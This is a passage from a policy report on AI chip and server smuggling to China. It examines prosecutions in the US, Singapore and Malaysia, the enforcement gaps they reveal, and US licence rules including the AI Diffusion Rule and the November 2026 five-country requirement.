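| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million worth of servers go to China |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits again; days later, BIS asks it to hold all shipments |
| December 2025 | A Commerce Department officer inspects Company-1's purchases |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors announce the charges |

Super Micro's own screening was the best chance to catch the diversion. The company knew how fast the orders were growing and could have asked where the machines would run. Running all 9,200 servers would take roughly 90 to 130 megawatts before cooling, which would require a very large data centre by Thai standards. The defendants allegedly used false leases to get around this problem, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis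 of the indictment. A call to the landlord or the electricity company might have exposed the false leases. The same analysis says Liaw and Chang worked to get holds lifted and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

Putting a customer on hold also did little good if the same buyer could order through another company. Super Micro put Megaspeed on hold around February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and told him that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

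The export filing contained much less information. American exporters must tell the government electronically what they are shipping, its value and who will receive it. A filing for servers on their way to Super Micro's own site in Taiwan would have looked like a routine transfer within one company. The shipment from Taiwan to Company-1 was a reexport, and reexports don't require a filing with US customs. BIS could still have noticed the pattern in commercial trade data, as Bloomberg's reporters did later. The spring surge came just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for Thailand, and a rush of orders before such a deadline is a reason to look closely at the buyers.

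At delivery, the people handling the boxes had the most information, because a logistics firm that repacks servers and arranges their transport to China knows where they are going. Super Micro's engineers might also have noticed the diversion, since a customer building a large AI cluster normally wants help installing it. US export law applies to a foreign logistics firm that moves the servers, but BIS has little practical power over one that does no business in the US.

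Many of the servers had gone by the time inspectors arrived. Prosecutors say the group filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. That is close to the roughly 1,900 that $510 million would buy, so the auditors may have been checking the spring deliveries.

The idle machines were a warning even if they looked real. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2025, 2,107 working servers could have earned about $24 million a month, so a real cloud company would have wanted to switch them on quickly. A check that involved seeing a random selection running would have been much harder to pass than a count.

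The Commerce Department's officer came in December, four months after BIS asked for the hold. Prosecutors say Sun lied to the officer, and they also have video of the preparations from the day before. The inspection produced evidence for the prosecution but could not recover the servers.

### The Houston case

Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025, involved a simpler route. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They bought chips in the United States under false pretences and misdescribed them when shipping them. Prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand.

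The warehouse made the case easier to investigate. Agents could watch it, get a search warrant from a local judge and seize what they found. The government took more than $50 million in chips and cash. The Super Micro defendants allegedly did their repacking abroad, after a sale whose paperwork looked lawful. Smugglers who learn from the two cases will prefer to repack abroad, which requires a convincing foreign buyer and works best with someone inside the manufacturer.

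Suppliers have caught some schemes early. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, also from March 2026, alleges that the defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and planned to send them through Thailand. Referring to a failed scheme through Thailand, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

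### Agents, inspectors and fines

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025, which paid for writing rules and deciding licence applications as well as enforcement. Prosecutors say servers worth more than twice that amount went to China in three weeks of 2025. Congress raised the budget by 23% to $235 million for 2026, although the administration had asked for $303 million.

In recent years BIS has had roughly 150 special agents to investigate exports of every kind, including aircraft parts for Iran and electronics for Russian missiles. It also has about a dozen export control officers abroad. In Asia, they have been posted to Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore and New Delhi. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

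These officers share end-use checks with other embassy staff and with agents who fly in from the United States. In each check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether a controlled item is where it should be and is being used as promised. BIS completed between 1,000 and 1,500 checks a year worldwide in the early 2020s, and most had nothing to do with AI. Visiting an office to look at one machine tool takes an hour or two, but matching the serial numbers of 2,000 servers can take a team several days. The number of completed checks therefore shows little about how well BIS can inspect data centres.

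More officers would help most in places like Bangkok and Johor, where one extra person would be a large increase. The officers would also need technical training, since someone who has never worked in a data centre may not recognise a replica server.

The penalties are already heavy. Besides prison, ECRA allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. These can reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the machines it had sent to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea.

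How much such fines deter depends on the chance of getting caught. Epoch AI guesses that one in four smuggled shipments has come to light. If BIS caught that share and always fined the seller twice the shipment's value, the expected fine would be half the shipment's value. That would wipe out a reasonable profit for a manufacturer, but it would not deter a foreign shell company that has spent its money by the time investigators arrive.

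### Why charges come late

The Super Micro prosecution was fairly quick. The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne, and the charges came two and a half years later, ten months after the largest known diversion. A trial in 2027 would still come about three years after the first big purchases, and by then the servers will have done much of their most valuable work.

Part of the delay comes from the nature of the offence. A sale to Thailand was lawful at the time, so investigators had no crime to pursue until they had reason to believe the servers had moved on. A criminal conviction under ECRA then requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, and a supplier can always say that the customer lied. Prosecutors usually need messages, payment records or an insider's testimony, but obtaining records from another government can take a year or more, and smugglers often use encrypted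 messaging.

Investigators may also let a scheme continue to identify the people behind it. Arresting a broker after the first suspicious shipment might stop 200 servers but warn everyone else involved. Waiting is harmful when the goods are AI chips, because each further shipment adds to China's computing power for years. BIS can ask a supplier to stop shipping before charges are filed, as it did in August 2025, although this also alerts the buyer.

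Payments sometimes reveal a scheme sooner than shipping papers. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors say a small company called ALX Solutions exported chips from October 2022 to July 2025 and sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reported that ALX received no money from those freight companies but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024. A bank could see the payments and customs officials could see the shipping addresses, but neither necessarily saw both. Automatically matching payments to addresses could have raised suspicions more than a year before the arrests.

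### Inspections need the host country's consent

Under international law, a government may exercise police powers in another country only with that country's permission. US law can make it an offence for a Thai company to send chips to China, but American officers still need Thailand's permission to search the company's warehouse in Bangkok.

Governments agree to end-use checks mainly because they want continued access to American technology. BIS strengthened that incentive in October 2022. If a host government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put that company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. A company could move a warehouse full of servers in those four months, so the policy is more useful for threatening future supplies than for finding chips.

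Local authorities can act much faster if they have their own laws to enforce. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over illegal exports of AI servers, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China. Taiwan has its own export controls on such servers, so its police did not need to wait for US authorities.

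### Stronger duties for suppliers

BIS already advises chip sellers on how to spot diversion, in guidance issued in May 2025. The warning signs it lists include a customer who cannot show that a data centre has enough power and cooling for the machines. Ignoring this advice makes it easier for prosecutors to show that a seller knew about the diversion, but failing to check does not itself break any rule.

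The most direct change would be to make these checks compulsory for large orders. Before shipping, a supplier would have to confirm the buyer's premises and power supply with the landlord and the electricity company, and later verify that the machines were running. Even basic questions about a buyer can help. In the Florida case described in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes.

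A seller's own checks are of limited use if its executives are in on the scheme. Regulators could require that only the compliance department can lift a hold, and that an outside firm with no ties to the sales team carries out the audits. Nvidia has moved partly in this direction. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) notes that in November 2026 the company announced a new compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board, after US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in its checks.

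A rule could also require suppliers to tell BIS whenever they refuse or suspend a customer, much as banks report suspicious payments. Super Micro put Megaspeed on hold about four months before Nvidia stopped selling to that customer. A report in February 2025 would have let BIS warn Nvidia and other server makers that spring.

Nvidia argues that it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised sales channels. This is a fair objection to making a chip designer responsible for every resale, but it is weaker when a company sells a thousand servers directly to one buyer. Compulsory checks would also cost money and delay honest customers, and nervous suppliers might turn away small Asian companies. Requiring checks only on orders above, say, 500 chips would spare most buyers, though smugglers would then split their orders.

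Reporting can overwhelm investigators. American banks file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than anyone can read closely. The chip trade has so few large customers that BIS could probably handle the volume if suppliers reported only real refusals and not every unanswered question.

### Paying whistleblowers

Many people, including warehouse workers, brokers and accountants, must have known something about the diverted servers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay such people 10% to 30% of the fines the government collected with their help. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million.

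The model comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2011. It suits smuggling because a tip from inside a warehouse can arrive while the servers are still there, and it costs BIS far less than posting another officer abroad. Large rewards also make conspirators less willing to trust one another.

Critics of such programmes worry that employees will go straight to the government instead of raising problems internally, or wait while the violations and the reward grow. False tips would also take up a small agency's time. Regulators can reduce these problems by rewarding people who report early and refusing to pay anyone who planned the offence.

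It would be harder to protect informants abroad. A logistics worker in Shenzhen who told US officials about a shipment could face prosecution in China, and American laws against retaliation would not help. A reward funded by fines would also be worth nothing when the only company at fault is a shell company with no assets. Congress could set aside a fund to pay for tips that lead agents to the chips, whether or not anyone pays a fine.

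## Malaysia and Singapore: what transit countries police themselves

Police in Malaysia and Singapore can search a local warehouse without a foreign government's permission, but only to investigate an offence under local law. Breaking US export regulations is not in itself a crime in either country. Malaysia responded by requiring a permit for AI chips leaving the country. Singapore has charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to server makers about who would use their machines.

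### Malaysia's permit

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) has required a permit to export, transship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin. The rule covers a company in Johor that sells its old servers containing these chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, and a crate of them that spends one night at Kuala Lumpur airport on its way to Hong Kong. Companies need no permit to import the chips into Malaysia.

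The permit is based on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction. Goods on the act's strategic items list always need a permit. MITI had not specifically listed these AI chips, so it used section 12, a catch-all clause for unlisted goods. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods will be misused, as the ministry explained in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025).

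The exporter first checks the chip against a technical annex, then sends an assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, which decides whether a permit is needed. The main chip category has the same scope as the American category 3A090, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. The ministry's announcement mentions only American chips, but the directive covers any sufficiently fast chip.

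The law firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) gives the maximum penalties for failing to notify, in Malaysian ringgit (RM):

| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally or knowingly | RM10 million (about $2.4 million), 10 years in prison, or both | RM20 million (about $4.9 million) |
| Unintentionally or unknowingly | RM5 million (about $1.2 million), five years in prison, or both | RM10 million (about $2.4 million) |

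The prison terms are serious, but the fines are low for such expensive goods and, unlike BIS fines, do not rise with the value of the shipment. Malaysia's highest fine is less than half the value of a shipment of 30 servers that its customs officers seized in October 2026.

The permit requirement may also be narrower than MITI's announcement suggests. Section 12 concerns "restricted activity", which the act defines as supporting weapons of mass destruction or dealing with people who do. Rahmat Lim therefore read the duty to notify as applying only when the exporter has reason to suspect a link to such weapons. A trader in Penang that sold 50 servers to a Chinese online shop that wants a better chatbot could argue that it did not have to notify anyone, because nothing about the sale suggests weapons.

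MITI takes the broader view. In November 2026 it repeated that companies must get a permit before sending such chips out of Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry could remove the doubt by adding the chips to the strategic items list, since listed goods need a permit whatever their use. It said in July 2025 that it was considering this, but its November 2026 statement still described only the original requirement.

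According to Baker McKenzie, a permit application must include a reexport licence from the country where the chips originated. A trader sending B200s to China would therefore need BIS approval before getting a MITI permit. This requirement comes close to enforcing a US control, although MITI says Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

Malaysia also promised to cooperate with the United States on export controls in the trade agreement they signed in October 2025. The promise does not seem to have changed MITI's legal position, since the ministry repeated its stance on unilateral controls a year later.

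### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers have announced two large seizures since the permit requirement began. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million) that had passed through the free commercial zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport without permits (The Star, *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil*, 2026). The paperwork described the servers as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026).

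On 15 October officers found 30 more servers in the airport's free zone, worth about $12.2 million and declared as electric components. The servers were in transit between two Asian countries that officials would not name. Customs linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Investigators called in a Malaysian company that had helped with the October shipment, but no charges had been reported by mid-November. MITI does not appear to have published how many permits it has granted or refused.

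The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, more than twice as much as the June ones, so they probably contained newer chips. The two seizures total 102 servers, about 1% of the number that Company-1 is estimated to have bought in the Super Micro case. They show that Malaysian officers can find smuggled servers, but not how many they miss.

A free zone is an area where traders can land, store and repack goods without paying import duty, because for tax purposes the goods have not entered the country. Most of this trade is ordinary, such as a distributor flying in a pallet of laptops and splitting it into orders for three countries. If Malaysia charged duty on laptops that nobody there will use, the distributor would take the business to another airport.

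This arrangement also suits smugglers. Customs officers normally have a financial reason to check what is in a crate, because the duty depends on the contents. Goods in transit are exempt from duty, so a false description loses the government no revenue and is less likely to attract attention. The Strategic Trade Act covers transit and transshipment, but officers still have to decide which crates to open.

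Customs services everywhere open only a small share of cargo, and no inspection rate for AI servers passing through Malaysia or Singapore is public. Thirty servers with eight chips each weigh about four tonnes, while Kuala Lumpur's airport handles more than a thousand tonnes of cargo a day. Officers could improve their chances of finding smuggled servers by comparing a shipment's weight with its insured value. The October shipment weighed four tonnes and was worth $12.2 million, or roughly $3,000 per kilogram, which is extraordinary for electric components. Smugglers can lie about the value too, but they might then be unable to insure the shipment for its full value.

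### Why Singapore uses fraud charges

Singapore bases its export controls mostly on lists that groups of countries have agreed on. The American limits on AI chips are unilateral, so a company in Singapore can break them without breaking Singapore's export law. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says the government does not enforce unilateral controls. The government does expect companies to take foreign controls into account, and objects to anyone dishonestly using a connection with Singapore to get around them.

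This position makes practical sense because Singapore trades heavily with both the United States and China. If it automatically enforced American restrictions, Beijing could ask it to enforce Chinese ones, such as limits on exporting minerals.

Prosecutors can use fraud law to get around the problem. Server makers ask buyers to say who will use the machines, partly because a sale to the wrong user could violate US law. A buyer in Singapore who lies in reply may have committed fraud there, wherever the servers end up. The fraud is unusual because the supplier is paid in full but loses the chance to refuse the sale.

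An anonymous tip started Singapore's main case and led to the nine arrests of February 2025. Lim (2025) reports in *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* that police and customs officers raided more than 20 places and that prosecutors charged three of those arrested. In March, prosecutors told a court that the case involved servers worth about $390 million.

The main defendants worked for the Aperia Group, a Singaporean technology business. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 the defendants told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out. He also allegedly pretended to work for the company (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

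| Date | Charged | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming | Fraud |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, Aperia's finance chief | Conspiring with Wei and Woon to commit fraud |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud by false representation |
| July 2026 | The same four people | Further fraud charges, with money laundering or fraudulent trading |
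| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Money laundering, over 917 servers |

None of the first four defendants had entered a plea by the start of July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). No convictions have been reported since. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Wei, Aperia's chief executive, allegedly used more than S$38 million from the fraud to help buy it. Police also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

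### The case of the 917 servers

Singapore also brought the most recent charges, on 13 November 2026, against Shi and two companies he helped run, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The Singapore Police Force announced them in *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

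The charges fall under a 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of crime, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. The two companies can be guilty if they had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from a crime when they acquired them, even if they never lied to Dell or anyone else. Shi faces 41 counts for allegedly consenting to the purchases as an officer of the companies.

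This approach lets prosecutors follow the servers from one buyer to the next without proving that any servers reached China. But it depends on the earlier case, because the servers are proceeds of fraud only if Aperia committed fraud. Prosecutors also have to show what the buyers had reason to believe, which may be hard if Aperia told them it had bought the servers honestly.

Shi could receive up to 10 years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each count. Each company could be fined S$1 million or twice the value of the criminal benefit on each count, whichever is greater. Police have not published the value of the 917 servers. If each had eight GPUs at the price used earlier, roughly $34,000 each, the servers would have cost about $250 million, so the fines could in theory reach $500 million. All three defendants are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

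### Nvidia's sales in Singapore

American lawmakers suspected Singapore partly because of Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of revenue from Singapore in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, ten times as much as two years earlier and about 18% of its worldwide total. Singapore has six million people and little room for data centres, so the figure looked like evidence of enormous smuggling.

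Most of the revenue was attributed to Singapore simply because Nvidia assigned sales to the place where customers received their invoices. Suppose an American cloud company orders $100 million worth of chips for a data centre in Japan through its Asian purchasing office in Singapore. Nvidia bills the Singapore office and sends the chips to a factory in Taiwan, which builds them into servers and ships them to Japan. Nvidia's accounts then show $100 million of revenue from Singapore, although none of the chips went there.

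Nvidia said that shipments to customers based in Singapore produced only 2% of its revenue that year, according to Lim. That would be about $2.6 billion. In February 2025, Singaporean minister Tan See Leng told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Sales billed to Singapore made up 22% in one recent quarter, according to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026).

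The large gap between billing and shipping is therefore not evidence of smuggling. The low shipping figure does not rule out smuggling, since even 1% of Nvidia's revenue that year would pay for tens of thousands of chips. The figure may also exclude servers like those in the Aperia case, because Nvidia sells chips to a manufacturer such as Dell, which then sells the finished server. A broker in Singapore can also arrange a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia without the goods passing through Singapore.

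### Evidence in other countries

Prosecutors in Singapore can charge someone for lying about a server's end user, but the proof of where the server went is usually abroad. In March 2025 the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said Dell and Super Micro servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. He had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*).

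Singapore's police wanted records from Super Micro for a separate investigation that included Megaspeed, and in July 2025 they asked US authorities to get the company to cooperate. By November 2026, after several more requests, they had received "limited information or assistance", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. American prosecutors were pursuing their own case against Super Micro's co-founder for part of that time, which may explain some of the US reluctance. Six of the people Singapore is investigating have also stayed out of the country since February 2025.

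Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November 2026 that his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. This is hard to reconcile with Shanmugam's account, unless the earlier request was informal or Anwar meant only Megaspeed. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that three days earlier the trade minister, Johari Ghani, had said Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority".

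The government then changed course quickly. On 13 November, MITI said it was checking with customs whether the subsidiary's chips had left Malaysia. On 19 November, the deputy trade minister told parliament about a wider review of chips that had entered or passed through the country (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Malaysian customs could have started these checks without a foreign request, because it already had the import records and the permit requirement was more than a year old.

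### Chinese tenants and data-centre money

The export permit requirement does not apply to chips that stay in Malaysia. A data centre in Johor can rent its whole building to a Chinese company without asking MITI. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so the government may not know who these tenants are.

Malaysia's data centres probably hold many AI chips that serve the Chinese market. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves that market, according to Teoh. Much of that will be ordinary computing, such as storage and online shopping. But if AI chips used only a tenth of the Chinese share, they would draw 70 megawatts, more than 70 times what a cluster at the limit in § 744.24 uses.

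Nvidia has stricter rules for its cloud partners than Malaysia has for data centres. Partners must provide some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. These rules have the same weakness as Microsoft's contract with G42, and they do not bind a company that bought its servers elsewhere.

Malaysia has a strong financial reason not to look too closely at who uses its data centres. They accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of the national total, up from 0.4% in 2021. A strict rule on Chinese tenants could empty half of existing capacity. China is also Malaysia's largest trading partner, and renting to Chinese companies is legal under Malaysian law.

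But Malaysia also needs American chips. Bankers told Teoh in November 2026 that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled while lenders waited for Washington's new restrictions. After the United States introduced a licence requirement for both Malaysia and Singapore that month, Johari promised to tell all 117 approved data-centre projects how to comply, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). MITI had already warned companies about "secondary sanctions" when it introduced the permit in 2025, meaning penalties on businesses that deal with customers another country has barred.

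Singapore's leaders give similar reasons for acting. Tan See Leng told parliament that keeping access to advanced technology was in the national interest. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore should not be "used and abused" as a conduit by companies evading American controls, according to the journalist Wong Pei Ting's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

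Malaysia could learn much more about rentals without adopting American policy. It could require data centres to report any customer renting more than, say, 500 advanced chips, along with that customer's ultimate parent company. Chinese companies could still rent, and the largest operators already collect some of this information for Nvidia. The main drawback would be political, because Washington would probably ask for the reports and Beijing would object if Malaysia handed them over.

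## US licences for whole countries: the AI Diffusion Rule and the five-country list

Malaysia and Singapore can act against diversion only when a local law covers it. The United States can require a licence for every advanced chip sent to countries like these, whoever the buyer is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has twice tried to impose licence requirements on whole countries. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered nearly the whole world, but it never enforced the rule. In November 2026 it introduced a licence requirement for five countries.

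### Three groups of countries

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but how easily they could get one, or avoid needing one, depended on the destination:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, faced almost no limits. Companies headquartered in these countries could receive chips there without a licence.
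- China and the other Country Group D:5 countries, along with Macau, stayed under a presumption of denial.
- All other countries, well over 100 of them, had a cap on how much compute they could import.

The cap for each country from 2025 to 2027 was 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 of the faster B200s. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta, with about half a million. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. By the estimate given earlier, Megaspeed alone imported the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s into Malaysia and Indonesia, more than twice the two countries' combined caps.

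Much of the trade would not have counted towards the cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger companies could apply for one of two new kinds of validated end-user status. Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied countries. These companies could place up to 7% of their AI compute in any one capped country and a total of up to 25% outside the favoured group, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's cap.

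The National version was for companies from the capped countries. Each approved company could have built up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 if it met BIS's security standards. The caps therefore mainly limited companies that BIS had not approved, and gave them a strong incentive to seek approval.

### Objections and repeal

Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken America's lead in AI without making the country safer. The European Union objected because only ten of its 27 members were in the favoured group. A German company could have bought chips freely for a data centre in Frankfurt but would have faced a cap on chips for one in Poland.

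Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This argument was weak in the short term because China had few chips to sell. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. The argument was stronger in the longer term, since a government planning a national AI programme might avoid a supplier that could cap its purchases.

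Anthropic supported the rule but thought the exemption for small orders was too generous. A smuggler with 20 front companies could have bought 34,000 H100s a year through it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure whether parts restating older guidance still applied.

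The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and a control on the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule described earlier and an exception for companies that manufacture chips.

### The five-country requirement

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. This requirement is separate from § 744.24, which applies worldwide but only to data centres with enough Chinese business. A Malaysian hospital that buys one server with eight H100s to analyse scans falls under the country requirement even if it has never dealt with a Chinese company.

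| | AI Diffusion Rule | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Where a licence was or is needed | Worldwide, with broad exceptions for 18 allies | Five countries, in addition to those that already needed one |
| Limit per country | 790 million TPP for most countries | No fixed cap |
| American companies | Could build in capped countries, within limits, after approval | Exempt if the supplier reports the shipments |
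| Companies from allied countries | Could apply for the same approval as American ones | Need a licence |
| Status | Never enforced, mostly repealed | In force |

The exemption covers buyers and end users that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the reports. Stan says the reports are monthly. If they include serial numbers, BIS could use them to check later whether the machines are still in place.

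Companies from allied countries do worse than under the Diffusion Rule. A Japanese telecoms company can buy 5,000 B200s for a data centre in Osaka without a country licence, but it needs one for the same chips in Singapore, where an American rival does not.

The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, and the change could take effect overnight.

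### The same shipment to Johor, twice

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has two orders, each for 1,000 B200s to be delivered to the same industrial park in Johor. One is from the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, and the other is from a Malaysian-owned competitor. At the price implied by Megaspeed's import records, each order is worth about $34 million.

The server maker can ship the American company's order as soon as it is ready, and then report it. For the Malaysian company's order, it has to apply to BIS and wait. If that takes 90 days, the Malaysian company loses about 2.2 million chip-hours, which at $2 per chip-hour is about $4.3 million in rent, or 13% of the purchase price. It may also have to pay interest on its building loan, and its customers may sign with the American company in the meantime.

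If both companies plan to rent 500 of the chips to Alibaba, both orders need a licence under § 744.24. If they plan to rent out 300, only the Malaysian company needs a licence. The exemption can therefore give an American company an advantage even in serving Chinese customers.

The Malaysian company could instead lease its building to the American company, which would own the chips and qualify for the exemption. The rule could therefore badly hurt Malaysian cloud companies, though it may do little harm to Malaysian landlords. A Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented them all to Microsoft would probably still need a licence, because BIS would likely treat the company running the machines as their end user.

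The security argument for the exemption is that US authorities can demand records from American cloud companies and prosecute their managers. But a US headquarters is only a rough guide to whether a company can be trusted. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling. An exemption based on a company's security record would fit the risk better, but BIS would have to assess each company, much as it planned to under the Diffusion Rule.

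A Chinese group can't avoid the controls by opening an American office. The older headquarters test separately requires a licence for a Californian subsidiary with a Chinese parent, even though the subsidiary might appear to qualify as a company headquartered in the United States.

### Why these five countries

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion and, elsewhere, an "unacceptable" risk. These are different standards, since a risk can be above normal and still acceptable. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the determination.

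Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia are probably on the list because of the publicly known smuggling cases described earlier. There is less evidence for including Indonesia. Megaspeed had data centres there, but Indosat bought its chips to rent to a Shanghai AI company, which is not diversion.

The US had been considering a licence requirement for some of these countries since at least July 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted one for Malaysia and Thailand.

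The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out that BIS never explains why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. TikTok, which ByteDance created, announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre there.

If that is the reason, BIS listed Brazil because of a prospective Chinese tenant, not because anyone had smuggled chips through it. The listing would also close a gap in § 744.24. Suppose a Brazilian company buys the chips and TikTok uses them only to recommend videos. Section 744.24 exempts recommendation systems, so it would not require a licence for the shipment, but since November such shipments have needed one because they are going to Brazil.

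A list based only on known cases would probably include Taiwan and Japan. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over AI server exports, and American prosecutors say smugglers ordered servers for Megaspeed through a company in Japan. BIS may have left Taiwan and Japan out because they are close allies. Taiwan also has its own controls on AI servers, and TSMC makes the chips there, so a licence requirement could disrupt production.

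Publishing a short explanation for each country's listing would help both BIS and the countries. If a government knows its country was listed because cargo in a free zone goes uninspected, it can start inspecting the cargo and ask BIS to take the country off the list. Without an explanation, the government has to guess the reason and may conclude that nothing it does would make a difference.

### How the listed countries responded

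Singapore responded carefully. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two ministries issued a joint statement the morning after BIS released the rule. The ministries did not criticise the rule, and were talking to affected companies and US authorities, including about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

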